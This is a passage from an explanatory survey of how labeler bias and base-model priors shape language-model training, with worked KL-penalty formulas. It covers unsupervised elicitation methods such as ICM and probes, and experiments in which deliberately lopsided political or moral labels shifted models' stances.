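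The worry is realistic, since Dubois and colleagues report that their annotators strongly preferred longer answers and lists. ICM isn't given the Alpaca labels, so it can't learn this preference from them, but it may get a similar one from pretraining. One example would be the raters' preference, described earlier, for text to which a base model assigns high probability. ICM would score higher by sharing the labelers' bias than by avoiding it. Its 68.0% could therefore reflect less noise, better judgment or a shared bias, and the answer key can't be used to tell which. A better test would use verdicts from a different kind of judge, or comparisons in which the researchers had deliberately made the longer answer worse.

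One result is hard to explain by noise alone. Wen and colleagues took the majority of ten GPT-4o judgments for each training label, which should have removed most random error, yet those labels did no better than one person's. They suggest that the human data used in GPT-4o's post-training limited its judgment. Perhaps GPT-4o had learned the tastes of different labelers.

The advantage is also small, at 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 comparisons. The published margins, ±0.6 and ±0.7, cover variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test comparisons, which could easily shift either score by 1.5 points. The training labels may also matter less than they seem to. When Shrivastava and colleagues prompted the base model with a single Alpaca example carrying a random label, accuracy came within a point of what they got with several correctly labeled examples. The examples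 seem to help more by reminding the model of the task than by showing it which answers someone prefers.

Wen and colleagues ran another test with a firmer answer key, in which the model had to identify the man's post in pairs of blog posts by a man and a woman. The key is the bloggers' self-reported gender, so labelers' tastes can't affect it. Training on ICM's labels led to 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for correct labels. Five human annotators reached only 60%. The base model contained information that the labelers lacked, presumably generalizations about how men and women write, which can be accurate on average and still unfair to individuals.

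### A chat assistant without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant from the Claude 4 Sonnet base model. Production data is too long to fit in one prompt, so they used fine-tuning instead of prompting. They split the comparisons into groups, trained a model on all but one group, and used it to relabel the group left out. They trained a reward model on the resulting 5,000 labels, then used reinforcement learning against it to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

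The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where a careful person can check the answer. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which was probably also trained on human labels. The chat and safety results could therefore have the same problem as the Alpaca results, which is that the judge favors the same kinds of answers as the labelers.

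In the June 2025 announcement, the assistant trained without human labels beat the one trained with them when both were based on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the two performed about equally. Results from these assistants' reward models suggest that the amount of human data matters too. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat the one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the evaluation, most of the reward models did little better than chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. So good labelers can still teach a strong base model something, at least if they provide enough labels.

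People still chose the standard the ICM assistant used to compare outputs, which was whether one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. Anthropic states that the method gives limited control over the resulting model and still requires people to write a task description or constitution.

### Concepts the base model doesn't have

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a labeler who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and used ICM to decide which poem was better. It did no better than random guessing, because the base model's idea of a good poem doesn't include mentioning the sun.

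When labels contain a quirk like this, the failure is useful, because a base model that can't predict the quirk won't reproduce it. But a base model may be just as unable to predict some of the rules in a developer's instructions. For example, a company might forbid its model from naming a particular drug dose for legal reasons that nobody discusses online, and ICM would leave out that rule as well as the quirk.

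Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. In their account, the supervision comes from the base model's prior. Searching for coherent answers favors those that the prior can describe briefly, and they prove that the worst-case guarantee on accuracy is tightest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. A pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process because it has learned from the most data, but the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse.

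Coherence also differs from consensus. Qiu and colleagues give an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% never use it. Among that 70%, half put mustard on their burgers and half use something else. Independently of that choice, half put ketchup on their fries and half use something else. Mayonnaise is then the least popular choice for either food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, at 30% against 17.5% for any other, so a search for the most coherent pair of answers would choose it.

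ICM's version of the score leans even further in this direction because it considers only how well each answer predicts the others. In this example, anyone who puts mayonnaise on burgers always puts it on fries, so the pair would get a perfect score even if only 1% of people ate that way. A small group with very predictable opinions can therefore outscore a large group whose opinions vary. It is unclear whether this happens often, since the search builds its labels gradually and may never reach the minority's set of answers.

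### Opinions and moral judgments

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries had answered survey questions. They put ICM's labels into a prompt as examples and had a chat model predict each country's most common answer to other questions. Average accuracy was 71.7%, about the same as the 71.2% they got using real survey answers as examples. With no examples, accuracy was 63.9%.

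The average includes two countries where ICM gave no significant improvement (Nigeria and Russia) and one where accuracy fell (Brazil). Mahbub and colleagues then added four real survey answers for each of the three lowest-scoring countries (Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain), on the questions where the model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points. The researchers attribute the poor results to a lack of pretraining text about some populations, which is plausible for Nigeria but hardly plausible for Britain.

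Adding the survey answers made ICM's labels match the public more accurately but made them less coherent. A little human evidence therefore corrected an error that increasing coherence further would not have removed. Mahbub and colleagues ran these searches with a single random seed, so the size of the improvement may depend partly on luck.

They also found that ICM's labels worked better as examples than equally accurate but less coherent labels. Wen and colleagues found the same in their own tests. A model can learn a rule more easily when its examples follow it consistently. But a wrong rule applied consistently may also be easier to learn than scattered errors.

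The answer key for moral questions is usually a record of opinion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on 2,024 questions from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. For all four base models, ICM's labels agreed with the key at least 81% of the time, and ICM did about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. But the Norm Bank is crowdsourced, and its makers present it as a description of what participants thought, not as a standard. A high score therefore shows that a base model can predict those participants' judgments, but not that the judgments are right or that a different crowd would agree with them.

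Alizadeh and colleagues' other main result is about equal treatment. They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted how often a model failed to affirm a right. Base models failed on 11.97% of claims, chat models on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. The smallest improvements were for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

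ICM has an advantage on this test because the expected answer depends on which right is in question, not on the kind of person. ICM searches for labels that predict one another, so it will tend to treat all 213 kinds of person alike. The test is meant to encourage this, and it may be a real benefit of the method. But ICM would have the same tendency where two groups needed different answers.

### Features more salient than the truth

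A set of claims can usually be sorted in several coherent ways. Political statements, for example, divide into true and false, and also into left-wing and right-wing. An unsupervised method may sort by the most salient feature, meaning the one most prominent to the model, whatever the task. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that features with no connection to knowledge could satisfy the consistency conditions of a leading method. They also showed experimentally that earlier unsupervised methods picked out the most salient feature. Wen and colleagues introduced mutual predictability to address this problem.

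Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Some probes needed no labels, while others learned from correct labels on an easy task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the same direction in the activations would indicate truth on harder tasks.

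The test closest to the problem of biased labels used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method ran on Llama 3.1 8B twice, once with a prompt about political leaning and once with one about factual accuracy.

All the methods sorted statements by leaning when the prompt was about leaning, as they should have, but nearly all of them also did so when the prompt was about accuracy. The only exception was a group of methods that combined many probes. A developer without an answer key would have received a consistent set of labels for "factually correct" that mostly reflected which side a statement was on.

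They found a similar problem with comments from news sites. When they asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods, though not bootstrapping in this case, produced labels that matched the comment's toxicity at least as well as its explicitness.

A third set-up used GSM8K, where these methods normally do well. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution, and the researchers added a line in which a professor endorsed one of the two, picked at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. The professor's opinion may have had more effect than these superficial features because web text gives a model plenty of practice in tracking what people believe.

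### Confidence where there is no answer key

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether these methods can tell when a question has no correct answer. They mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what society should do, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims intermediate scores.

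They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from variation within the mathematics problems. If $G$ is the set of mathematics scores, $Q$ the set of political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_Q$ their averages:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(Q) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_Q)^2}$$

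Suppose a method gives half the solutions +4 and half −4, and gives half the political claims +1 and half −1. The averages are both 0, the variances are 16 and 1, and relative confidence is 94%. If the political claims also got +4 and −4, relative confidence would be 50%.

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60% with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these methods did well on the mathematics, so general weakness doesn't explain the low scores.

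The methods failed in two main ways. Some learned to separate mathematics from politics, which makes the gap between the averages large and the score low. Others treated the political claims as ordinary facts. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026), a summary of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct. This political lean would be unsurprising if the training text leans the same way. The method's confidence is as troubling as its lean for a developer who hopes to avoid politically biased labelers, because nothing in the output would show that the method had switched from labeling arithmetic to labeling political opinions.

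The model contained the information needed to do better. When the researchers trained a probe with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim, it separated the two kinds of question well. However, setting those targets required someone to decide first which claims were matters of opinion.

### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. One combined a search for consistent labels with correct labels on an easy task. This brings back human judgment, but only on questions where nobody has a reason to be biased, such as which number is larger.

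The other was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in case the most salient feature wasn't truth but one of the others was. In one version, they reversed a probe's predictions if it disagreed with the group on more than half the examples. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did better on the easy task.

The one success on LIAR came from combining probes taken from the main directions of variation in the model's activations. The same approach failed on the news comments, where toxicity still dominated. No method did well on every test, and a developer without an answer key would have no obvious way to choose among them.

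The tests also have limits. The salience experiments used a fairly small model, and truth may be more prominent in a larger one. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic. They also suggest that better consistency checks might help. For LIAR, such a check would have to link statements by what they imply about the world, because knowing that two statements come from the same side of politics doesn't show whether either is true.

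## What happens when the labels are deliberately lopsided

Most developers train on the labels and rely on the starting model to limit how much the labels can change the trained model. To test this, researchers have trained models on labels deliberately made to lean heavily to one side. The models usually adopted the labels' slant. When a model did stay close to its starting point, short training often seems to explain it better than the KL penalty does.

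### The KL penalty as a formula

RLHF looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ that give the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability the starting model gives that answer, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best possible $\pi$ is

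$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and put the result back into the objective, which becomes $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when its two arguments match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

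The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence to get an updated belief. The base model's probabilities are the prior, and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the evidence. With only two answers, it reduces to

$$\text{new odds} = \text{base model's odds} \times (\text{labelers' odds})^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives answer B a 30% probability, and labelers prefer B 80% of the time. The labelers' odds are 4 to 1, which the reward model fits with a score gap of $\ln 4$. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the base model's odds of B by 4, from 30:70 to 120:70, so B ends at 63%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies the base model's odds by $4^2 = 16$, and with $\beta = 0.1$, by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

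| Base model's probability for B | Result with β = 1 | Result with β = 0.5 | Result with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | almost 100% |

The 63% falls between the two sources' figures, but the 87% is higher than both. This can happen even with $\beta = 1$ if both sources lean the same way. A base model at 60% and labelers at 80% give 86%, whereas a plain average would give 70%. If the sources share a bias, RLHF can end up further from the truth than either source alone.

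In the bottom row, by contrast, $\beta = 1$ and B ends near 4% even though four in five labelers prefer it. This is good if B is a prejudice common among labelers, but bad if B is a correction that web text rarely contains.

Developers choose one $\beta$ for a whole training run, but no single value gives the right result for both kinds of question. The question that starts at 30% needs a $\beta$ of about 0.62 to end at the labelers' own 80%, and the one that starts at 1% needs about 0.23.

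The Bayesian reading also fails on the point most relevant to labeler bias, which is how much to trust the labels. Someone using Bayes' rule properly would give more weight to reliable labelers and discount labels on topics where the labelers probably share a bias. The reward model's score gap depends only on how the votes split, so 80 votes out of 100 and 80,000 out of 100,000 both give a gap of $\ln 4$. Raising $\beta$ discounts good labels as much as biased ones.

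Lambert describes the penalty as a way to keep a model from maximizing the reward model's score to the point of writing nonsense, and says most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. Developers didn't adopt it to correct bias, and according to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), they almost always anchor it to the model they have after SFT rather than to a raw base model.

### Preference collapse

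*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about this formula. It first considers the case with no penalty, in which the model always gives the response that 51% of labelers prefer. Some penalty is therefore necessary for the preferences of the other 49% to have any effect.

Xiao and colleagues mainly criticize the KL penalty. Even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly, the trained model's split between two responses matches the labelers' split only under special conditions, such as $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives both responses the same probability. Otherwise, the starting model's preference between the responses carries over to the trained model. In the extreme case, where the starting model gives one response a probability of 0%, no reward can raise it. They call this **preference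 collapse**. Replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance doesn't remove the problem, because they also compare the trained model with the starting one.

To see how often the extreme case arises, they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities within each pair. The starting models very often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread.

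Length may account for much of this imbalance, as Xiao and colleagues suggest. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of about 50%, a response that runs 20 tokens longer than another is about a million times less probable, even when both express the same opinion. A model can therefore give one wording a far higher probability than another and still be fairly balanced between the views they express, once the probabilities of all possible wordings of each view are added up.

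Their remedy follows from splitting the penalty in two:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi(y)]}_{\text{favors varied answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y)]}_{\text{favors the base model's answers}}$$

Xiao and colleagues keep the first part, with a weight of 1, and drop the second. The solution becomes $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$, so an answer that 80% of labelers prefer ends up with a probability of 80%, whatever probability the base model assigned it. They also prove that no essentially different penalty achieves this match.

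A model trained this way may stop writing readable English. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is, usually lower for more natural text) rose to 2,343.56, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The vast majority of possible token strings are meaningless, and the reward model had never learned to score them. Xiao and colleagues therefore reintroduced the base model in a smaller role. Only the labelers' preferences and variety count among responses to which the base model assigns a reasonably high probability, while the usual KL penalty applies to the rest.

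This version brought the trained model's preferences closer to the reward model's than ordinary RLHF did. The distance between them was 1.57 rather than 2.23 on Llama-2-7B, and 0.68 rather than 1.16 on OPT-1.3B. But this measure uses the reward model as the standard, so it can only show that the method copies the labelers more faithfully. Xiao and colleagues consider the starting model the source of bias, since nobody has aligned it yet. Someone worried about biased labelers would think the method removes a safeguard. The method makes most sense when the labelers are a fair sample of the public and the question has no correct answer, and Xiao and colleagues do limit their goal to questions of opinion.

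Later work draws different lessons from the same algebra. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview, uses "preference collapse" to mean what happens when developers remove the penalty, nearly the reverse of the original complaint. Both kinds of collapse can happen. With a very weak penalty, all the probability goes to the response most labelers prefer, as in the right-hand column of the table above. With a stronger penalty and a lopsided starting model, it all goes to the response the starting model favors.

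*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the problem to $\beta$, which controls both how much the starting model counts and how sharply the result concentrates on one answer. A developer who lowers $\beta$ so that labelers can overrule the base model also removes variety that nobody objected to. For example, if people are nearly indifferent between two synonyms, RLHF may use one of them almost every time. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that raising $\beta$ also has a drawback, because it keeps the model close to a starting point that matches human preferences less well.

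DPO has a further problem when the starting model strongly disfavors the answer labelers chose. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the training signal can fade before the model comes to prefer that answer. DPO measures progress relative to the starting model, so raising the chosen answer's probability from 1% to 4% counts as a success. With $\beta = 1$, the weight on an example falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as the model climbs from 1% to 50%, but only to 0.3 if the model starts at 30%. The effect is much milder at $\beta = 0.1$, where the weight for the first model falls only to 0.39. All the DPO experiments below used $\beta = 0.1$.

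### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They selected survey questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from polls of Americans, where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They did this for three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

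For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, raising the share of examples that gave the second group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The remaining examples gave the first group's answer. They used each group's most common survey answer instead of collecting judgments from labelers in that group.

They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) on these sets. Each model went through SFT, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both. **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question, here eight, and training favors the ones that score above the group's average. Any stage before the last used a balanced mixture.

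Liu and colleagues then counted how often each model gave one group's answer or the other's. If 70% of the training examples and 85% of the model's partisan answers were Democratic, the model had amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table averages their results over the three models and three pairs of groups. "Covered" questions are ones the model had seen in paraphrase.

| Training path | Amplification on covered questions | Amplification on other questions |
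|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The highest possible average is 25 points, since a model trained on a 90/10 mixture has only 10 points left to gain. SFT and DPO therefore produced well over half of the largest possible amplification. The only exception among the 45 combinations on covered questions was Qwen on education with DPO last, which leaned less than its training data.

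On questions the training data addressed directly, the choice of training path made more difference than the choice of base model. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining sets a firm limit, at least for such questions.

Some of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A model that learned a 60/40 mixture perfectly would give one group's answer a probability of exactly 60% on every question. Liu and colleagues counted only the top answer, so this model would side with that group every time and appear to amplify the imbalance by 40 points. Under a second measure that uses all the probabilities, amplification fell but didn't disappear.

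The second measure can exaggerate too, because the groups often barely differ. If one group splits 52/48 and the other 48/52, a model at 60/40 counts as agreeing completely with the first group. Still, people who use a model see its answers, not the probabilities behind them. If it nearly always gives its top answer, a 60/40 split looks one-sided to them.

The models' confidence fits the earlier account of calibration. With a balanced mixture, models trained only with SFT had an average confidence below 0.25, on a scale where 1 means certainty about one option, while models that had gone through DPO stayed between roughly 0.7 and 0.9. The KL formula predicts something like this, since with $\beta = 0.1$ even a 60/40 majority on a question becomes near certainty.

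On questions outside the training data, the models' answers shifted in the same direction as the mixture, but by less. The base model's prior may have limited the shift, or the models may have failed to generalize from one survey question to another. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the base models' initial leanings are unknown. Before this training, they picked the first option listed at least 94.9% of the time on the survey questions.

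The training also did little to preserve base-model leanings that might have offset the labels. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, and the DPO runs anchored each model to the version from the previous stage, which SFT had usually already made neutral.

In a second set of runs, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. They had learned to do this from examples in which GPT-5.4 argued for whichever answer the training set called for. On covered questions, their answers then roughly matched the training mixture, so a 70/30 training set gave close to 70/30 answers. Reasoning stopped the models from amplifying the imbalance in the labels, but their answers still leaned toward the majority label.

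### Restoring balance

Liu and colleagues tested whether balanced data can remove a political lean that a model has picked up. They used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, then trained each one further.

Whatever the model's starting lean, a second round of SFT made it politically balanced when the new data was somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic. But with DPO, balanced data left each model close to where it had started, and reversing a strong lean took a clear majority of examples from the other side.

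The KL formula explains the contrast. If the labels split evenly, the reward gap is zero, the multiplier is 1, and the best model under DPO is the starting model. Balanced labels therefore preserve an old bias instead of diluting it. With $\beta = 0.1$, bringing a 99:1 lean back to even requires about 61% of the labels to favor the other side. SFT has no such anchor to the starting model, and its target is the mixture of labels itself.

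GRPO preserved old leans for another reason. It can only reward answers that the model writes. If a model gives the other side's answer 1% of the time, there is only an 8% chance that at least one of eight attempts will contain it. When all eight agree, their scores hardly differ, so the model learns little. When GRPO came after DPO, no mixture produced an even split in 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions.

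A starting model can limit the effect of labels even without a penalty. It preserves whatever it already produces often, which in these tests was the bias the researchers had just introduced into it.

Models with balanced scores can also differ in how easily their individual answers shift, depending on their training history. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard the question and pick the opposing group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral throughout did so on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had started out partisan and ended neutral did so on only 5% to 7%.

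A political lean can spread even through labels that have nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had the partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three general tests, including grade-school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller model's survey answers leaned the same way politically as the model it had learned from. A developer who replaces human labelers with an AI model may therefore pass that model's political lean on to the new model.

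### One-sided preferences after different example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers, which are closer to what people ask of a chatbot. At many points during training, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

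Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised neutral responses on immigration by 38 points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca's example answers instead raised supportive responses by 15 points. The datasets' content explains the difference. Of the relevant WildChat conversations, 72.3% were neutral, often because the chatbot had refused to take a side, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach views on immigration, yet at most a few hundred thousand example answers changed stances the model had learned from trillions of tokens.

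Ordinary preference data then changed much less. In two popular datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in style, so the labels contained little information about values. The smaller changes fit the KL formula, since equal rewards leave the starting probabilities unchanged. However, on climate change, one method still raised support by 27 points.

The deliberately lopsided test came next. Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive response always won, and in the other it always lost. They trained on each version with three methods:

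- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with a KL penalty.
- DPO, which uses a starting model as its anchor.
- **Simple preference optimization (SimPO)**, a relative of DPO that has no anchor.

For the small Llama model trained on WildChat, the results on immigration were:

| Method | Change in support when support always won | Change in opposition when opposition always won |
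|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points | +8 points |
| DPO | +53 points | +46 points |
| SimPO | +15 points | +2 points |

Bhatia and colleagues credit the KL penalty with holding PPO back, and they found that a heavier penalty kept the model closer to its starting point. If they are right, this would be the best evidence so far that a starting model can withstand one-sided labels. But the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because its weight was only 0.05. At that weight, even a 4-to-1 preference among labelers would multiply the odds of the preferred response by about a trillion in a fully trained model, and these labels were unanimous.

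SimPO also moved little, even though it has no penalty or anchor. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its objective, which stops increasing the winning answer's lead once it is large enough. A simpler possible explanation for both PPO and SimPO is that their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was one-twentieth of DPO's. Learning rates aren't perfectly comparable across methods, but the difference is large enough that it's hard to attribute the results to the algorithms alone.

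PPO also behaved differently when the same experiment started from a model trained on Alpaca. When the labels always favored opposing responses, those responses rose by 16 to 54 points depending on the topic, compared with 0 to 14 points for the Llama model trained on WildChat. (The paper prints identical figures for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so one set is probably a copying error.) The listed penalty was the same in both cases. Perhaps the WildChat model took a side so rarely that PPO had few opposing responses to reward, since PPO, like GRPO, learns from the model's own answers.

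Bhatia and colleagues' account of DPO needs a similar correction. They describe DPO as amplifying stances the starting model already favored and only partly shifting the model toward others. That fits the immigration results but not the abortion results, where the model's mostly neutral starting stance didn't firmly constrain it. From that same starting point, unanimous labels raised opposition by 90 points in one version and support by 84 points in the other.

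They also report that smaller values of $\beta$ kept DPO closer to its starting model, the reverse of what the KL formula predicts. The formula describes a fully trained model, and a run with a fixed number of steps may end well before the model is fully trained.

### Feedback from politically sorted users

Labels could also become lopsided without one-sided hiring. Many companies train their models on feedback from users, who choose which chatbot to use. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if each company trained on feedback from its own users.

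They made two copies of the same model and trained both with DPO on the same 500 survey questions. One copy got feedback from simulated users who were 90% Democrats, and the other from users who were 90% Republicans. They then compared the copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, and repeated the whole procedure five times:

| Starting model | New questions on which the two copies disagreed |
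|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave the more Democratic answers on average. For Qwen, the split extended to topics that the researchers had left out of training. For instance, when they removed every question on foreign policy and tested only on foreign policy, the two copies still disagreed. Across four such topics, the copies disagreed an average of 34% to 40% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded the prompt. In the other two models, the split extended to left-out topics less consistently.

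The paper calls these "base models", but their developers had already post-trained them, so the experiment tests whether a finished chatbot resists lopsided feedback. The test is also deliberately harsh, because each simulated user chose whichever available answer was most popular in their party. If a party split 52/48 on a question, all of its simulated members chose the 52% answer. This made the labels more extreme than the underlying survey before training began.

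Even so, the copies disagreed far less than the KL formula allows. With 9-to-1 labels and $\beta = 0.1$, two fully trained copies should take opposite sides on nearly every training question where the parties disagree. The amount of training again seems to matter more than the penalty. When Törnberg and colleagues trained for half as long with steps a third of the size, disagreement on the new questions fell to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

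More feedback also made the copies disagree more. In a smaller Qwen model, disagreement rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50, although the party mix never changed. Under the formula, only the mix should matter, so the extra examples probably moved the models closer to the outcome the labels already implied. Stopping training early does limit the effect of lopsided labels, but it also limits whatever else the model learns from them. Xiao and colleagues report that OpenAI appears to have used this method.

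Changing the labels worked better. Törnberg and colleagues replaced a growing share of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. Disagreement fell from 31.9% with no shared feedback to 16.9% when half was shared and 3.8% when all of it was. The 3.8% is also a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance, since both were learning from the same public. These were single runs on one very small model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the decline was steady.

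Finally, they simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four chatbots, each of which then moved toward the views of its own users. A second force pulled every chatbot toward a common baseline, much as a shared base model might. The simulation's equations imply that if a chatbot's audience never changed its views, the chatbot would settle 83% of the way from the baseline to those views. Making the pull five times stronger would reduce that to 50%. The simulation places the baseline at the exact political center. If the baseline sat to one side, the same pull would draw all four chatbots toward that side.

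## Whose opinions base models and labeler-tuned models match

Törnberg and colleagues assumed a baseline at the exact political center. Researchers measure where real models fall by giving them opinion polls and comparing their answers with the public's. Early results suggested that base models resembled moderate Americans and that post-training moved models toward liberals. The finding about post-training has held up fairly well, but base models probably looked moderate because they tend to spread their answers almost evenly over the options.

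### How OpinionQA scores a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced OpinionQA, the poll dataset behind several of the experiments above, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers of 60 US demographic groups, and put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to "A", "B" and so on, dropped the refusal option, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

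The score for one question with $N$ ordered answers is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's. It measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. A perfect match scores 1. A model that puts everything at one end of the scale when the whole group is at the other scores 0.

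Here is an invented question about how much people trust scientists:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Confident model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Flat model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |

To match the public, the confident model would have to move 30% of its probability one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so $W = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1$. For the flat model, $W$ is only 0.5. The flat model therefore scores higher, even though it gives every answer the same probability and the confident model gives the most probability to the public's favorite answer.

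### The shift after post-training

The table gives the average scores of three OpenAI models. Ada is a small base model, davinci is a large one, and text-davinci-003 is a large model trained with RLHF.

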